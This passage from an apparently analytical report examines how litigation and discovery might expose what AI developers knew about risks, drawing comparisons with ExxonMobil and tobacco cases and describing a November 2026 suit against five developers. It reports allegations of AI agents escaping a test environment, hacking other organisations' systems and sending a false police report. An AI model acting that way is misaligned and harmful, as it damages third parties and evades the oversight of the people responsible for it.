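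The company's opposition to the bill raises the odds of concealed fear from 1:4 to 1.5:4, or from a probability of 20% to 27%. The probability that the company dislikes liability rises in the same proportion, because that explanation predicted the opposition equally well. If the same company opposes a second, similar bill, the probability of concealed fear should barely change, since whatever made it oppose the first would probably make it oppose the next.

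Other evidence would count for much more:

| Evidence | Chance if fear is concealed | Average chance otherwise | Ratio | Probability of concealed fear, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company opposes a strict bill | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Company supports searching outside audits | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |
| An internal document contradicts what it told legislators | 30% | 1% | 30 | 88% |
| No such document comes to light | 70% | 99% | 0.71 | 15% |

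The percentages are invented, and different ones would change the results. For instance, a company that is concealing its fears might well support the Illinois audits, which only test whether it follows its own framework. If the chance of that were 30% instead of 10%, a company's support for the audits would reduce the probability that it is concealing fears only to 16%. Finding nothing in public records also doesn't show that a company has no such fears, because a company that conceals its fears will usually conceal the documents too.

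The amendments a company requests can be more revealing than its position on the whole bill. Almost any business would ask for lower fines, but a company with an alarming internal assessment would have a particular reason to fight rules that let officials read it or let employees report it. SB 53 lost its requirement to publish risk assessments of models in internal use. A record of who asked for that change, and what they said in private to get it, would be more informative than a list of the bill's opponents.

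## How courts treat what a company knew

A court can order a company to hand over emails, test results and drafts that outsiders rarely see unless someone leaks them, Congress subpoenas them or the company offers access. Lawsuits are therefore one of the few ways to find out what AI developers believed while they were lobbying. But plaintiffs look for the evidence they need to win, and most legal claims depend on something narrower than whether a company was honest about its product.

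### When a public warning helps a defendant

A company's knowledge matters under several kinds of American law, and the same public warning can help it defend against one claim but weaken its defense against another.

| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | Effect of a public warning |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | The maker knew or should have known of a danger and gave no adequate warning | Helps, if it described the danger and reached the people at risk |
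| Consumer deception | Statements or omissions likely to mislead a reasonable customer | Usually helps |
| Securities fraud | A misleading statement that mattered to investors and, in most federal fraud cases, intent or recklessness | Helps, unless the company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility |
| Negligence | A failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm | Hurts, because the company evidently foresaw the harm |
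| Unfair competition (California) | A business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent | Helps against a claim of fraud, hurts against a claim of unfairness |

Vague warnings help least. An executive who says on television that AI might end civilisation has not told parents that a chatbot may encourage a child's suicidal thoughts. Warnings also don't help people who can't act on them, such as patients in a hospital where an AI agent has shut down the computers.

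A frank prospectus protects a company well because investors can act on its warnings, but it has to be accurate about the past. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook's shareholders sue over a statement that outsiders might misuse its users' data, which they alleged the company knew had already happened. Anthropic's prospectus first said that the company might miss a certain kind of acceleration. Anthropic then amended it, as that ruling would require, to disclose that it had already missed one of that kind.

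In negligence cases, a company's warning about a danger can be used against it. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan argues that courts should require developers to take care not to release AI agents that commit fraud, partly because the developers themselves recognise the risk. A company that had never mentioned the danger could try to argue that nobody foresaw it.

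### Why New York lost to ExxonMobil

New York's attorney general sued ExxonMobil in October 2018 for misleading investors about how it was preparing for climate regulation. The company had told them that its business planning accounted for the future cost of carbon emissions. The state alleged that it published one set of costs and used lower ones internally, which made its projects look more valuable than they were. The state sought between $476 million and $1.6 billion for shareholders.

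ExxonMobil replied that the two sets of figures measured different things. One estimated how climate policies around the world would affect demand for oil, and the other estimated the cost of a particular project's emissions. Justice Barry Ostrager ruled for the company in December 2019. He found that the state had not shown that the company's statements would have misled a reasonable investor, and noted that no investor had testified to being misled. New York lost even though its securities law did not require proof that ExxonMobil meant to deceive anyone.

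The trial was about planning assumptions in the 2010s, so Exxon's early forecasts and its newspaper advertisements were largely irrelevant. Ostrager wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case", and the verdict did not clear the company over climate science.

An investor who sued Anthropic over its August risk report would face a similar problem. Besides proving METR right about the understatement, the investor would have to show that the difference between "less than two" and "roughly two" mattered to someone deciding whether to buy shares.

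### Where the other climate suits stand

Later suits came closer to critics' accusations against oil companies. Kusnetz (2026), in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, counts more than two dozen that accuse the companies of misleading the public about climate change and obstructing efforts to cut emissions.

Judges have disagreed about whether these cases can proceed. Between 2022 and 2025 the highest courts of Massachusetts, Hawaii and Colorado let suits go ahead, while lower courts in Maryland and New Jersey dismissed similar ones, mainly because they thought state law could not govern emissions that cross borders. None of those rulings decided whether the companies had lied.

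One court did dismiss a case because of what the public knew. New York City had accused ExxonMobil, Shell, BP and the American Petroleum Institute of misleading consumers. It argued that consumers knew fossil fuels caused climate change and cared about it, but also that the companies had duped them by not mentioning the connection. In January 2025 a state judge held that the city "cannot have it both ways". An AI developer could argue more forcefully that the public knew about the danger, because its own chief executive may have told them.

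The Supreme Court then took up a suit that the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, had brought over the local costs of climate change. ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy asked the justices to block it (CBS News, *Supreme Court to weigh energy companies' bid to end Boulder climate-change lawsuit*, 2026). The Trump administration took the companies' side (Thakore and Kim, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*, 2026).

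After the justices heard arguments on 5 October 2026, Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, called the outcome an open question. Justice Samuel Alito had withdrawn from the case, so the other eight could split evenly. A tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place without settling the matter for other states.

The legal question is whether federal law bars such claims, so a victory for the companies would not mean that they had told the truth. The environmental law group Earthjustice warns in *What to Know About the Supreme Court's Big Climate Case* (2026) that the court could stop communities from seeking compensation under state consumer protection laws. Inside Climate News reported that Republicans in Congress introduced bills in September to shield oil companies from climate suits. A broad ruling or a new law could end many of the cases before a court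 decides what the companies knew.

AI developers might also try to use a broad ruling, by arguing that a model released worldwide, like carbon dioxide, is not a matter for one state's courts. They would have a weaker case than the oil companies, which can cite decades of federal law on air pollution.

### How lawsuits opened the tobacco companies' files

Before trial, each side in an American lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other. This process, called discovery, badly damaged the tobacco companies. Minnesota sued them in 1994 and obtained more than 30 million pages, including thousands of documents that the companies had tried to withhold as confidential legal advice. The companies settled in 1998 and agreed to keep the papers open to the public. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, relied heavily on internal papers when she found that the companies had broken racketeering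 law by deceiving the public for decades.

Discovery has played a smaller part in the oil suits. The companies spent years arguing that the cases belonged in federal court, and judges often put off discovery until they have settled such questions. Most of Exxon's best-known documents became public in other ways.

New York's investigation was unusual in forcing ExxonMobil to produce millions of pages of documents. In 2017 the state revealed that Rex Tillerson had used a second email account, under the name "Wayne Tracker", to discuss climate risks. But the state still lost in court because the documents didn't prove the particular claim it had brought.

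*Musk v. OpenAI* has already made years of OpenAI's private emails public, though they are mainly about money and control. Plaintiffs in a suit over safety could demand documents that Musk's lawyers had less reason to look for, such as unpublished test results and drafts of risk reports.

### The November 2026 suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four non-profits (Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI) sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. In their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they write that the companies "have been frank" about where the technology is leading, and they don't rest their case on concealment. After summarising the companies' predictions of catastrophe, they add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

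California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court order a business to stop an unlawful or unfair practice. The non-profits object to five practices, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026):

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves
- developing artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people at most mental tasks) or superintelligence
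- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack into other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

They also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance, which means harming the public's health or its enjoyment of property. What a company knew can matter a lot in such a claim. In 2017 a California appeals court held paint makers responsible for lead in old houses because they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. The plaintiffs in that case had to reconstruct what the companies knew decades earlier, while the non-profits can quote the executives, since courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements against it.

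The non-profits have more to quote from some defendants than from others. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe. The complaint's opening pages quote only Mark Zuckerberg from Meta, and his acknowledgement of "many important concerns", including misuse and keeping control of superintelligence, is much weaker than a prediction of disaster. The non-profits also quote Sam Altman as saying in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* gives a fuller version that begins with "I think" and includes "sort of", which the defendants' lawyers are likely to point out.

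Even an unhedged warning shows only what an executive believed. Recent incidents are better evidence of danger because they have already happened. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its allies cite the hundreds of OpenAI agents that got out of their test environment in July and hacked another company's platform. They say OpenAI did not discover this for days. They also describe AI agents trying to hack a university's digital library, getting into an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. OpenAI has acknowledged the July break-in, but the other claims remain allegations in the lawsuit.

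According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the non-profits want the court to stop the five companies from developing or deploying anything more capable than their most advanced systems as of 12 November. They also want it to forbid AI systems from independently conducting research into more capable AI.

Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no court response from any of the companies by the next day.

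If the companies argue that catastrophe is too speculative for a court to consider, the non-profits will read out warnings from the companies' own executives. OpenAI has already made this argument against Musk. It asked the judge to exclude testimony from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and called his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court*. The argument is awkward for OpenAI because Altman, its chief executive, had signed the same warning about extinction as Russell, though attacking an opponent's witness is different from telling the public that AI is safe.

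### Whether the suit can succeed

In September, before anyone had filed such a case, lawyers answered "not so fast" when Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* asked whether people could sue to prevent an AI disaster.

Federal courts had already rejected similar suits. In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii, asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to bar OpenAI's products from the state until the company adopted better safety measures. Hunt relied partly on warnings from AI leaders, including OpenAI's own. The judge dismissed the case, *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), because Hunt lacked standing, the personal stake required to sue in federal court.

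The judge gave three main reasons. The harms were too speculative, since Hunt had mostly described what AI "could" or "may" do. They did not affect Hunt differently from other residents of Hawaii. An order against OpenAI would also leave its competitors free to offer similar systems there. Hunt's expertise in AI safety did not count as a personal stake. The judge allowed Hunt to revise most of the claims and try again.

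The judge also cited the 2024 dismissal of *Cousart v. OpenAI*, a complaint about AI's risks to humanity. The federal judge in California who dismissed it accepted that the technology might raise grave concerns, but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

The non-profits have avoided some of these problems. They sued in a state court, where the federal rules on standing don't apply. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. The non-profits can also point to break-ins that have already happened, and they are suing five leading developers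 at once. Developers in China would still be free to carry on.

The scope of the order they want is a bigger problem. Their objection to systems that hack has a fairly strong legal basis because breaking into other people's computers is already illegal, but no law forbids building superintelligence. The companies will probably argue that California's legislature considered the danger when it passed SB 53 and chose to require disclosure rather than ban the technology. The state's Supreme Court held in 1999 that the unfair competition law cannot forbid what legislators have clearly permitted. But it also said that failing to ban something is different from permitting it, so SB 53 may not protect the companies.

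California judges can also decline to decide questions of complex economic policy, and whether to freeze an industry is plainly such a question. Hetzscholdt, a commentator who found much of the evidence about control persuasive, thought the case for this order "considerably more difficult". An order barring companies from testing hacking agents without independent checks on their containment would fit the evidence much better.

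If a court did order a freeze, it would be imposing something the companies may not legally be able to agree to among themselves. Bot Mutiny notes that CBS News has reported on a separate lawsuit accusing Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

The non-profits' theory is almost the reverse of the one in the climate deception suits, where plaintiffs have to show that an oil company misled people about a danger. The non-profits have to show that admitting a danger does not entitle a company to keep creating it. A win for them would not support the foreknowledge charge, because they treat the public warnings as true. Their approach also doesn't prove that the companies have hidden nothing, since plaintiffs without internal documents build their case on public ones.

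### Suits over harm to chatbot users

Suits over harm to individuals look more like the oil and tobacco cases, because some plaintiffs allege concealed knowledge. By June 2026, more than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI alone (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). The National Law Review analysed one complaint against an AI company that combined claims of failure to warn, deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance. Florida accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting the safety of ChatGPT, harming children and giving information to school shooters. Eight other states sued in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others.

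The most specific allegation about private knowledge concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. The law firm Edelson (2026) filed seven suits on behalf of victims and their families, alleging that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the shooter's account in June 2025 and that a safety team judged the user to be a credible threat to real people. OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the account and considered telling the police, but said the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. The claim that its staff had recognised a credible threat remains unproved.

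Courts have established little about what AI companies knew. Some judges have rejected the argument that Section 230, the law that protects websites from liability for what users post, also protects chatbots. Those rulings let cases continue but don't establish that the allegations are true. The chatbot company Character.AI settled with families who had sued it, but the settlement doesn't prove their allegations either.

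Florida's suit also now covers more than harm to individual users. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI said after the filing that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. It is unclear whether the suit caused the pause. If it did, the state attorney general's motion achieved more than SB 53, which does not require any developer to pause.

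Relying on courts might also lead companies to monitor less. In the Tumbler Ridge suits, the families are using evidence against OpenAI that its own monitoring created. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing dangers, which is especially worrying in AI because society depends on developers to find them. Negligence law partly counters this by covering dangers a company should have known about. But a plaintiff may struggle to prove that a company should have found a danger when only the company could have looked for it.

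Ramakrishnan adds that a developer facing ruinous damages might develop AI even faster, hoping to earn enough to survive. The article therefore recommends that government or neutral experts check how developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is hurt.
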